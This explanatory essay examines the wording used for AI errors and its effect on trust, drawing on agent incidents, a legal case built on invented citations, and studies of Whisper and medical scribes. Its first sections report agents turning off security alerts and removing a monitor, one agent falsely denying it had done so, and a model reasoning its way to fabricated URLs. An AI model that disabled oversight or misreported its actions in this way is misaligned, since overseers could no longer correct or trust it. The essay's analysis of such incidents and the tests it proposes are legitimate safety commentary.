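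On 3 October, the Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to stop the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that while moving a program, the Astra agent had removed its monitor so that the result would match an existing version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. OpenAI reported several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

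The parrot comparison describes only part of the Sol agent's mistake. The agent applied an instruction about messages to something that resembled a message but served a different purpose, as one might expect of a parrot. But according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then wrongly took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

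"Hallucination" describes at most one sentence of all this, the Astra agent's false denial. A truthful report would have lowered the agent's hallucination rate but would not have undone the monitor's removal. It would still have helped a great deal, because the user could have put the monitor back.

OpenAI said the behaviour could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed on too hard with a legitimate task. It also said that it had no "satisfying explanation" and had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. It is developing tests for such a tendency. The two explanations do make different predictions, which suggests what useful tests would look like:

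| Situation | If the agent is over-eager to finish the task | If it tends to evade monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| The version to be matched lacks a monitor and several harmless features | It removes all of them about equally often | It removes the monitor more often than the rest |
| The user clearly orders it to keep the monitor | It almost always obeys | Some removals continue |
| Nothing in the task concerns the monitor | It leaves the monitor alone | It sometimes removes it anyway |

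OpenAI's disclosure established that the agent's denial was false, but not why the agent made it. The agent may have lost track of its earlier change, produced a sentence that usually ends reports on successful jobs, or concealed the removal. Whatever the reason, the false denial is enough to justify checking such reports.

### From a parrot to a flock

Critics of language models have had to decide whether their older terms still suit agents. In February, Salvaggio (2026) wrote in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that the parrot "frame holds", and he called agents, in which several models' outputs feed into one another, a "stochastic flock". In a later post, *On Flocks* (Cybernetic Forests), he backed away from using the parrot metaphor for agents, though he still didn't disagree with it. He had defended it to a room of agent designers and concluded that many people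 stop listening once they hear the phrase. He also mentioned that Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, had since published a piece called "AI is not a stochastic parrot".

Bender saw a downside to giving way. She told Salvaggio that the hostility towards the phrase was connected to misogyny, and asked him to consider what it meant that he could simply walk away from it. He agreed about the misogyny. His reasons for changing the wording are about who will listen and don't bear on whether the description is accurate.

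Salvaggio keeps the 2021 paper's concern about accountability. He imagines a small town that uses AI-written code to schedule rubbish collection. The program sends requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night. Nobody has read a false sentence, and nobody notices the fault until the rubbish piles up. He thinks errors are harder to trace when agents make them than when they appear in a single chatbot reply, and that they may harm people far removed from the decision to use an agent, such as a retiree wrongly denied benefits. This criticism applies even if the systems are useful, and Salvaggio says serious critics never relied on the systems being useless.

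The Medicare breach supports his argument, because OpenAI could not answer for an action it hadn't noticed. It also shows that accountability can come from outside the model, since a parliament can summon an executive, even if it does so late.

Other parts of his argument are weaker. He writes that hallucinations are mathematically impossible to eliminate and links to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but Kalai and colleagues argue there that they are inevitable only for base models. Adding agents also doesn't always compound errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes mistakes in 10 of 100 tasks, and a second agent reviews the work and catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving two. If six of the ten come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the reviewer misses all six and about one of the other four, leaving seven. A group of agents can therefore be more reliable than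 a single model or hardly better, depending on how many mistakes its members share.

### "Lied" and "rogue"

Words that describe agents' actions better than "hallucination" often imply more intent than the evidence supports. To lie usually means to say something one believes is false in order to deceive. The full headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) adds that the agents "then lied about it", but OpenAI reported a false denial by only one of them and did not establish that agent's intent. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi complains that o3 "just says things", many of them untrue. This is closer to what Frankfurt calls bullshit, speech without concern for truth, than to the lying in the title.

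"Rogue" similarly suggests a machine that has abandoned its orders. Science Media Centre's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* used the word for a separate incident in July, when an OpenAI agent broke out of a test. The Medicare agent seems to have been pursuing its assigned task by means that nobody had authorised. A company that watched only for agents disobeying orders could miss one that oversteps while trying to help.

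AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents work for long periods on their own computers. Its report *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers 16 models, each observed for dozens to hundreds of hours. The agents made many false statements that served their own interests, but the report does not call these lies, because AI Digest found no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it meant to lie and then did so.

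Some evidence points the other way. Halstead and Westover report that when they gave certain very difficult tasks to o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, its written reasoning frequently revealed intentional deception. Futurism describes an earlier case in which a user asked OpenAI's o1-preview for references and its reasoning included the line "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The resulting links are hard to call a lapse of perception or a gap in memory, because the model had just correctly stated what it couldn't do. It is less clear that they show intent, since written reasoning can be a poor record of what a model computes, as Claude's textbook account of its addition showed, and the "plausible" links might have been meant as placeholders.

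Writers can avoid assuming intent without using mild language. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was about a "security vulnerability", a phrase that draws attention to the weakness in the agency's server and away from the agent that had used it. Calling over-persistence "benign" likewise attributes a reassuring motive before anyone has established it. "The agent removed the monitor and said that it had not" conveys the seriousness of what happened without assuming intent, and can be confirmed from the logs.

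## What people think a chatbot does, and whether wording changes their trust

In early 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research because he assumed it was "like a super search engine". ChatGPT invented at least six court decisions, and he relied on them in a federal case. Judge Castel's findings in *Mata v. Avianca* cover what Schwartz said he had believed and how he had checked the cases, so they are unusually detailed evidence of how a wrong idea of what a chatbot does can affect trust in it.

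### How a lawyer checked cases that didn't exist

Schwartz's client said a serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, but only in state courts, and he needed federal decisions on whether a bankruptcy could extend the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to them. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, so he asked it to argue his client's side, then to "provide case law", and later to "show me more cases".

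Schwartz thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, which only returns documents that exist somewhere. When he looked up one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, he assumed that ChatGPT had. He testified that he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." The failed search was good evidence that the case was fake, but he took it to mean that the case was hard to find.

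The decisions looked authentic at a glance, with case numbers, citations in the usual form and the names of real judges, but a closer reading would have raised doubts. *Varghese* begins as a claim about one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man, whose airline had overbooked his flight. Another invented decision cites itself as a precedent.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in two legal databases. In May he told the court that this assurance had misled him. But in June he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer would be false. He now said the reply had confirmed that ChatGPT responded "without regard for the truth", which is close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit.

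Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. He also rejected Schwartz's claim that he still couldn't imagine the cases were invented after the airline's lawyers and the court had both failed to find them. Schwartz's belief that he was using a "super search engine" may therefore explain the first filing, but it is a poor excuse for what followed. Castel ordered Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to jointly pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

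LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He relied on ChatGPT's output without having any view of ChatGPT. A better description of chatbots would have helped him only if Schwartz had heard it first, or if it had led LoDuca to ask where the cases came from.

### More than 2,000 court decisions

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of similar cases, listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. It grew by about five decisions a day, although some of the additions may be older decisions that had only recently been found.

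The database kept by Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, so the number of affected cases is probably higher. It can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no invented material. Its growth may reflect wider use of AI and more alert judges as well as careless lawyers.

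Many of the people responsible had no lawyer. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyers and self-represented litigants had most often used chatbots. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, take the continuing cases as a sign that awareness and general warnings may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip. That is reasonable, but the database can't show how many people the publicity has made more careful, because people who check their citations don't appear in it.

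### Databases, brains and friends

Schwartz's assumption is common. In an August 2025 survey by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database. That belief is less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web, but the model still writes the answer and can misreport the search results.

The belief also gives people a reason not to check. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025). One respondent who did not check ChatGPT's answers trusted that they came from "valid Google sources". Another had thought ChatGPT was "reputable".

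The largest collection of such ideas comes from Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They sorted the 11,790 usable metaphors into 20 groups. The most common were tool (10%), brain (10%) and search engine (9%). Library made up 5%.

The metaphor group closest to "parrot" was "mirror", which covered anything that reflects, imitates or mimics people. It made up only 4% of the metaphors and became less common over the period. Comparisons to search engines and computers also became less common, while people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant.

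To measure these changes, Cheng and colleagues scored every metaphor automatically. For human-likeness they used a language model to compare the probabilities of different pronouns in place of "AI":

A = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

"He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so the teacher metaphor has a score above zero and counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors grew by 34% over the period. A metaphor's warmth and competence scores depend on how close its numerical representation is to words such as those for kindness or skill. Average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

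These last two figures are hard to interpret. Warmth is scored from −1 to 1, so a 41% rise could be a small change if the starting point was near zero. Some metaphors were also scored oddly, with "It grinds my gears" rated as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Such mistakes may matter little in an average of thousands of metaphors, but they make the score for any one person unreliable.

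### How far metaphors predict trust

The participants also answered questions about their trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in trust they could predict, adding one kind of information at a time.

| Information used | Variation in trust explained |
|---|---|
| Date, age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of AI use | 12% |
| The above and the group of the metaphor | 15% |
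| The above and its human-likeness, warmth and competence | 21% |

The metaphors therefore added 9 percentage points. The paper also describes this as a 75% increase over the first row alone, which is correct but sounds more impressive. The remaining 79% of the variation comes from other causes or from errors in measuring trust and metaphors.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Human-likeness predicted trust less strongly than warmth or competence did. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, so thinking of a chatbot as a person doesn't always go with trusting it.

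These correlations don't show that a metaphor changes anyone's trust. Someone who has had good results from a chatbot may start to call it a friend because they already trust it. People also wrote their metaphor before they rated their trust, and having it in mind may have strengthened the correlation. Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause and effect. Their advice that designers be careful with words such as "friend" and "assistant" is a sensible precaution, but it goes further than a correlation can support.

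### Giving people different descriptions

An experiment can separate cause from correlation by randomly assigning people different descriptions of the same thing. Psychologists have done this with other subjects. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues cite, people who were told that crime was a virus infecting a city were more likely to favour rehabilitation than people who were told it was a beast preying on the city. This is evidence that a metaphor can affect opinions about policy, but accepting a chatbot's answer is a different kind of decision.

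Pranav Khadpe and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with AI in 2020. Participants were given a metaphor describing an AI assistant and then worked with it. Its replies were secretly written by people who did not know which metaphor each participant had been given. Participants whose metaphor suggested low competence rated the assistant better afterwards than those whose metaphor suggested high competence. One likely reason is that low expectations are easier to meet. The experiment is good evidence that descriptions can change how people judge a system, but the replies came from people, and the study did not test whether participants accepted false answers.

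A direct test of whether wording changes trust would compare the effects of "hallucination", "stochastic parrot" and a plain word such as "error". Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of how people deal with mistaken AI advice, and their table includes no such comparison. The nearest evidence comes from studies that exposed people to what the phrases describe, either a model's randomness ("stochastic parrot") or an invented answer ("hallucination").

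### Ten answers instead of one

A chatbot normally gives one answer, so users don't see the randomness that "stochastic" refers to in "stochastic parrot". In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people at a university one answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same question, and a third version in which colours marked similar passages. The participants then rated their trust in the model and how human it seemed.

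The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on either rating, but with so few participants, this is weak evidence that there is no effect. As a rough guide, a simple comparison within a group of 19 reliably detects only differences of at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The cards about AI risks that Zhou and colleagues tested lowered trust by less than half a standard deviation, and this study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

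In the interviews, people drew opposite conclusions when GPT-4's answers to a question varied. Five participants saw it give conflicting answers to a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. One participant decided that GPT-4 "has no idea what it's talking about" and called the output "word salad", which is close to the parrot description. Another found the variety "very lifelike". A participant with a different question thought that differing answers showed how much the model knew.

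Agreement between answers could also mislead people, so showing them that a model is random doesn't by itself teach them what the randomness means. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, they wouldn't even check it on Google. Swoopes and colleagues print a set of ten answers to a puzzle, eight of which open by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother because she is the oldest in her family. Two of those eight then contradict themselves and settle on Clarissa. A user who went by the majority of the opening sentences would have chosen the wrong woman.

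### After a hallucination

Ryser and colleagues asked users how hallucinations had affected their trust in chatbots. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Some said they trusted ChatGPT with everyday questions but not with university work.

The survey itself lowered some people's trust. It included an example of a hallucination, and one participant wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Another had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to give it up. These remarks suggest that an example can have a strong effect on people who didn't know about the problem. They don't show whether the word "hallucination" contributed, because everyone saw the same word.

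The unchanged half is hard to interpret as well. These people may have thought of hallucinations as rare lapses, or they may have been cautious from the start, as one participant reported. People's accounts of their own behaviour were not always consistent. In the whole group, 38% said they always checked what ChatGPT told them, but some of them also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. A global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

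### Less trust is not always better judgement

A warning can make people suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate reliance from scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). Schwartz verified *Varghese*, in the sense that he looked for it, but relied on it anyway. Most of the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, and few measured scepticism directly.

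The difference affects what a good description should achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. One user accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. A second user, who has seen a general warning, accepts 60%, also whether right or wrong. A third has learned where the chatbot tends to fail, and accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. When users reject an answer, they either guess, and are right half the time, or look up the correct answer.

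| User | Wrong answers accepted | Final score if they guess the rest | Final score if they look up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 18 | 77 | 82 |
| Suspicious of everything | 12 | 68 | 88 |
| Suspicious in the right places | 8 | 82 | 92 |

The general warning cuts the number of accepted errors by a third. But a user who can only guess still ends up worse off, because they also reject many right answers. A user who can look things up does better, but has to do so 40 times. The user who knows where the chatbot fails looks things up only 20 times and gets a higher score.

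Experiments have found a similar pattern. Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tested three interventions on 400 people solving logic and estimation problems: a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three reduced excessive reliance in some conditions but generally failed to make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after deciding badly. Spearing and colleagues (2025) lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but this did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI misinformation. A general "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning also failed to change how medical students used its advice.

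Specific information has worked better so far. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found that telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them detect its errors and decide when to rely on it, across three kinds of task. If this holds for chatbots, "it often invents references to court cases" should be more useful than "stochastic parrot" or "hallucination", because it points users to something they can check. Blanchard and colleagues call this evidence promising but limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared risky and less risky subjects within the same experiment.

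### The wording of the answer

Users see a chatbot's answers far more often than descriptions of chatbots, and the wording of those answers can also affect trust. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording of an explanation to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

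Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were provided or when the explanation was visibly inconsistent. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. However, *Varghese* had what looked like a source, and a citation helps only if the reader looks it up and believes the result.

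Companies' advertising can also undercut their warnings. The US Federal Trade Commission fined DoNotPay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. A customer who reads such an advertisement and then a small-print line about possible mistakes has received two conflicting descriptions of the same product. Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as reliable invites people to treat its answers as already checked.

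### A rare lapse and a harmless bird

The two phrases could mislead people in opposite directions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater objected that "hallucination" makes errors sound like rare lapses. If it does, a user may trust a fluent answer unless something about it seems strange. This is plausible, but Ryser and colleagues' survey can't confirm it because they didn't ask people what they took the word to mean.

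"Stochastic parrot" may instead lead people to expect too little. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that the phrase suited early language models but argue that it no longer suits models that write out intermediate steps and correct themselves, because a parrot learns nothing from its own utterances. In their view, the phrase encourages people to assume that what differs from human speech must be worse. People who know little about language models might then underestimate them, which would leave the public more exposed to the risks and weaken demand for regulation.

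Kempt and Lavie offer no data for this effect on the public, and the opposite is also possible. The 2021 paper used the phrase to argue for more caution, and someone who believes that a chatbot has no grasp of meaning may want strict limits on its use in courts or hospitals. Kempt and Lavie's argument is more convincing for dangers that come from what a chatbot can do than for dangers that come from its mistakes. Someone who thinks a chatbot only repeats text has little reason to worry that an agent might get into a government data portal, but may still be careful with the facts it reports.

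One person can also make both mistakes at once. Schwartz told the court that he couldn't fathom ChatGPT producing fictitious cases with captions, judges from the correct locations and detailed facts. Because he underestimated what it could write, he mistook convincing fake decisions for real ones. Someone who took "parrot" to mean that chatbots can only repeat existing text might likewise have reasoned that ChatGPT couldn't write a court decision, so it must have copied one.

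## Medical transcripts and notes: invented sentences and missing ones

When Schwartz doubted *Varghese*, his only evidence was a search that found nothing. Medical transcripts and notes are easier to test because researchers can compare them with a recording of what people said. They can then count the sentences that a system added and, with more work, the ones it left out.

### What Whisper added

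OpenAI released Whisper, a program that turns speech into text, in September 2022. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested it on 13,140 recordings of about one sentence each, and reported the results in *Careless Whisper* (2024). The recordings came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talked about their lives, described pictures or retold stories such as Cinderella.

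The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice, at most a few weeks apart. They looked for transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the speaker had said. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added words about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the second added words about sticks dipped in egg wash. The researchers checked by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

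The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Some added violence or sexual content, and others added names, relationships or illnesses. In one, a boy who was about to take an umbrella went on to kill "a number of people". In another, the sentence "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." ended with "Thank you for watching!" The researchers were judging what such text could do in a court record or a patient's file, and did not trace any actual injury.

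Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Silence and background noise made up 41% of the first group's recordings and 15% of the second's, and Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper sometimes generates words from the noise in a pause. Their statistical model, which also accounts for age, education and other differences, gives some support. In that model, going from 15% to 41% non-speech multiplies the odds of invented text by

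exp(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28

That effect is modest. Aphasia also had a separate, statistically weaker association, so pauses may be only part of the explanation.

De Boer and colleagues accepted the word "hallucination" for these speech-recognition errors. "Parrot" also fits "Thank you for watching!", a stock phrase from online videos. Koenecke and colleagues connect the phrase to reports that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. But OpenAI made those transcripts to train GPT-4, so they are only indirect evidence of Whisper's own training data.

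### What changed after the first tests

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings again, and only 12 still produced invented text. Some improvement was likely by chance, since Whisper's output varies between runs and they had picked recordings on which it had failed. But these recordings had produced 312 faulty transcripts in 374 attempts, or 83%, and chance can't explain a fall to 6%. The researchers attribute the improvement to an update to Whisper the month before.

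They found no comparable invented text when they ran the same 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. This shows that speech recognition doesn't have to fail in this way, but the other services may still invent text on different recordings, since these were ones on which Whisper had done poorly.

An Associated Press story in Fortune (October 2024) brought the findings to a wider public and contrasted them with OpenAI's description of Whisper as having near "human level robustness and accuracy". Researchers have since worked on repairs. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that sounds without speech could make Whisper produce text, but that certain phrases kept recurring. Software can therefore delete those phrases afterwards, although a list of common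 inventions won't catch rare ones. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version that produced no harmful inventions on Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

Whisper can also drop speech. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that whisper-large-v3 got 38% of words wrong for people with aphasia and 25% for other speakers. The worst results came partly from large amounts of invented text and partly from passages Whisper skipped after wrongly detecting "no speech". The *Careless Whisper* study looked only for transcripts that were too long, so it could not have counted skipped passages.

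### Notes written by GPT-4

An AI scribe, or ambient scribe, records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the medical note. Even with a perfect transcript, the model can add something false or leave out something important. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of error in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company with a product that writes such notes.

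The researchers ran 18 experiments with different instructions and procedures, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Each experiment covered 25 consultations, for a total of 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for support in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed an error as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

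The first three rows below are the study's results. The others are calculated from them for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, assuming the study's average error rate. The errors are those in the uncorrected drafts.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (17% of the errors) |
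| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Errors per day | 8.5 | 76 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Major errors per day | 3.7 | 12.7 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate (3.45%) was only a little over twice the hallucination rate (1.47%). This is because the hallucination rate is a percentage of the sentences in the notes, which averaged 29 each, and the omission rate is a percentage of the sentences in the transcripts, which averaged 110.

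Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

A rate of 1.47% also sounds low for something that happens several times a day. If errors occur independently, the share of 29-sentence notes with at least one hallucination is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

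Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share without changing the daily total. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) counted by document and found a similar figure. GPT-4 summarised 100 real emergency visits, and 42% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Relevant information was missing from 47%, and only 33% had no errors. Most of the errors were unlikely to hurt anyone, with an average score for potential harm of 0.57 out of 7.

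*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries written by language models, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates may differ partly because studies use different units, since the lowest is the same as Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence.

### How far the instructions matter

The daily totals above are based on a model from 2023 and an average that includes experiments that went badly, so they don't describe any particular product. In one of those experiments, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. The 25 notes written this way contained 25 major hallucinations, 30% of the total for all 18 experiments, and 47 major omissions.

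One revised prompt instructed the model to include all important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to mark a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript did not give it. Compared with an earlier prompt, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. The prompts differed in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from allowing "unknown".

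The experiment that did best on omissions had no major omissions and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get 1.6 major errors a day in the drafts instead of about 16. The researchers identified this version as one of the best after seeing the results, so it may do worse on new consultations. With only 25 notes, the true rate of major omissions could also be about one note in nine.

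Asgari and colleagues describe the error rates of their best versions as "sub-human", based partly on an earlier study of notes written by people. In their own comparison, however, clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts produced slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

### Why missing information is hard to see

Leaving something out of a note doesn't make any of its sentences false, so even a blank note would pass a test of faithfulness. Counting omissions also takes more judgement than counting false sentences. Every useful summary leaves something out, so the reviewer has to read the longer document and decide which of its details mattered.

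A strange addition is easier to notice than an omission. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the cardiologists' AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". A doctor would probably spot that at once, but if the scribe had left the drug out, the list of medicines would have looked normal.

An omission can also mislead the next doctor, who may assume that a patient has no allergies because the note lists none. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested current scribes on a set of consultations. In one of them, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies.

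### Three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues gave three commercial products the same 142 consultations, none of which involved real patients. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, and a panel of two models then tried to refute each suspected error, with a third to break ties. At least one error remained after this check in 31% of the notes, which would be about six notes in a 20-patient day.

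The products had no access to patient records, and some errors came from filling in details that a record might have supplied. One note named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the real name was inaudible. Excluding invented identities and dates from the count, the share of notes with an error falls to 25%.

Of the confirmed errors, 29% were additions and 23% were omissions. The largest group, at 33%, was information recorded incorrectly, such as a paracetamol dose written as half what the doctor had specified. The rest was misplaced or hard to classify. Counting only invented information would therefore miss most of the errors.

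Some errors are difficult to place in any of these groups. In one consultation, the doctor suggested a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two products recorded that the patient had received the splint. The doctor had mentioned the splint, so it was not invented, but the notes omitted the correction. Two products also recorded what patients said on the telephone as findings from a physical examination. On one call, the doctor had said that an examination was impossible.

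The 31% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model's instructions on a sample of suspected errors, the share it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. Two doctors upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked between them, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they saw to be real errors. The strict count may therefore be too low, or doctors may tend to agree when shown a suspected error.

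Evidence from ordinary clinics is similar but less detailed. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Fox and colleagues describe a pilot in which 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in summer 2024 and rated 356 of them. The most common concern was accidental omissions, which affected 18% of the rated notes. Doctors can only report the omissions they notice, so the true share may be higher.

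Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes that the provincial government had recommended. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the scribes regularly produced "incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information". That wording is more useful than "hallucinated" alone because doctors who read it know to look for three kinds of problem.

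Scribes can still be worth having. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues in which two scribes somewhat improved measures of doctors' burnout, but both continued to make clinically significant mistakes. Lukac and colleagues used a survey to find out about errors and did not check the notes.

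### Whether doctors catch the errors

Companies and hospitals rely on doctors to correct a draft before it enters the record. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors, points out that this works only if doctors review the drafts and are good at it. It says the published evidence addresses neither condition, because studies of scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload.

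Studies of speech recognition, an older technology, give some grounds for optimism about human checking. *For the record*, a review of the research, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also cites a simulation in which doctors needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. That comes to 90 minutes for 20 patients, and a doctor who adopted an AI scribe to save time will be tempted to spend less.

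Review may also catch one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a doctor catches 90% of major hallucinations and half of major omissions. At the average rates in Asgari and colleagues' study, 0.4 major hallucinations and 6.4 major omissions would remain at the end of the day. More warnings about hallucinations would then help patients very little, since nearly all the remaining major errors would be omissions.

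Required reviews sometimes fail. Fortune (2025) describes an NHS case involving a different kind of AI tool, in which a false diagnosis entered a patient's record even though a clinician was supposed to check the output first. Patients may notice errors a doctor misses, because they were in the room and know their own history. Healthwatch England, a patient organisation, began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) after people reported that scribes were causing errors in their records.

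### Official words for error, and who is responsible

Official guidance in England mostly uses plain words. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns of "output errors" and lists the clinical hazards as "missing critical information, incorrect information or context, or delayed outputs". It treats completeness separately from accuracy and says buyers should find out a product's rates of both omissions and errors. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and of poorer results for people with speech disorders. These terms don't explain why a model fails, but they help staff know what to look for, including problems such as omissions that the word "hallucination" doesn't cover.

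NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the person using the scribe "responsible and accountable for the accuracy" of what goes into the record. They must check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful. The guidance for buyers says that a hospital trust or medical practice may also remain liable for harm to a patient, although it can take action against the supplier.

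The doctor's check became more important in July 2026. In a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the UK's medicines regulator told hospitals that some products that only transcribe, summarise and draft text for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. Earlier guidance had said that products using generative AI to summarise probably would. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device.

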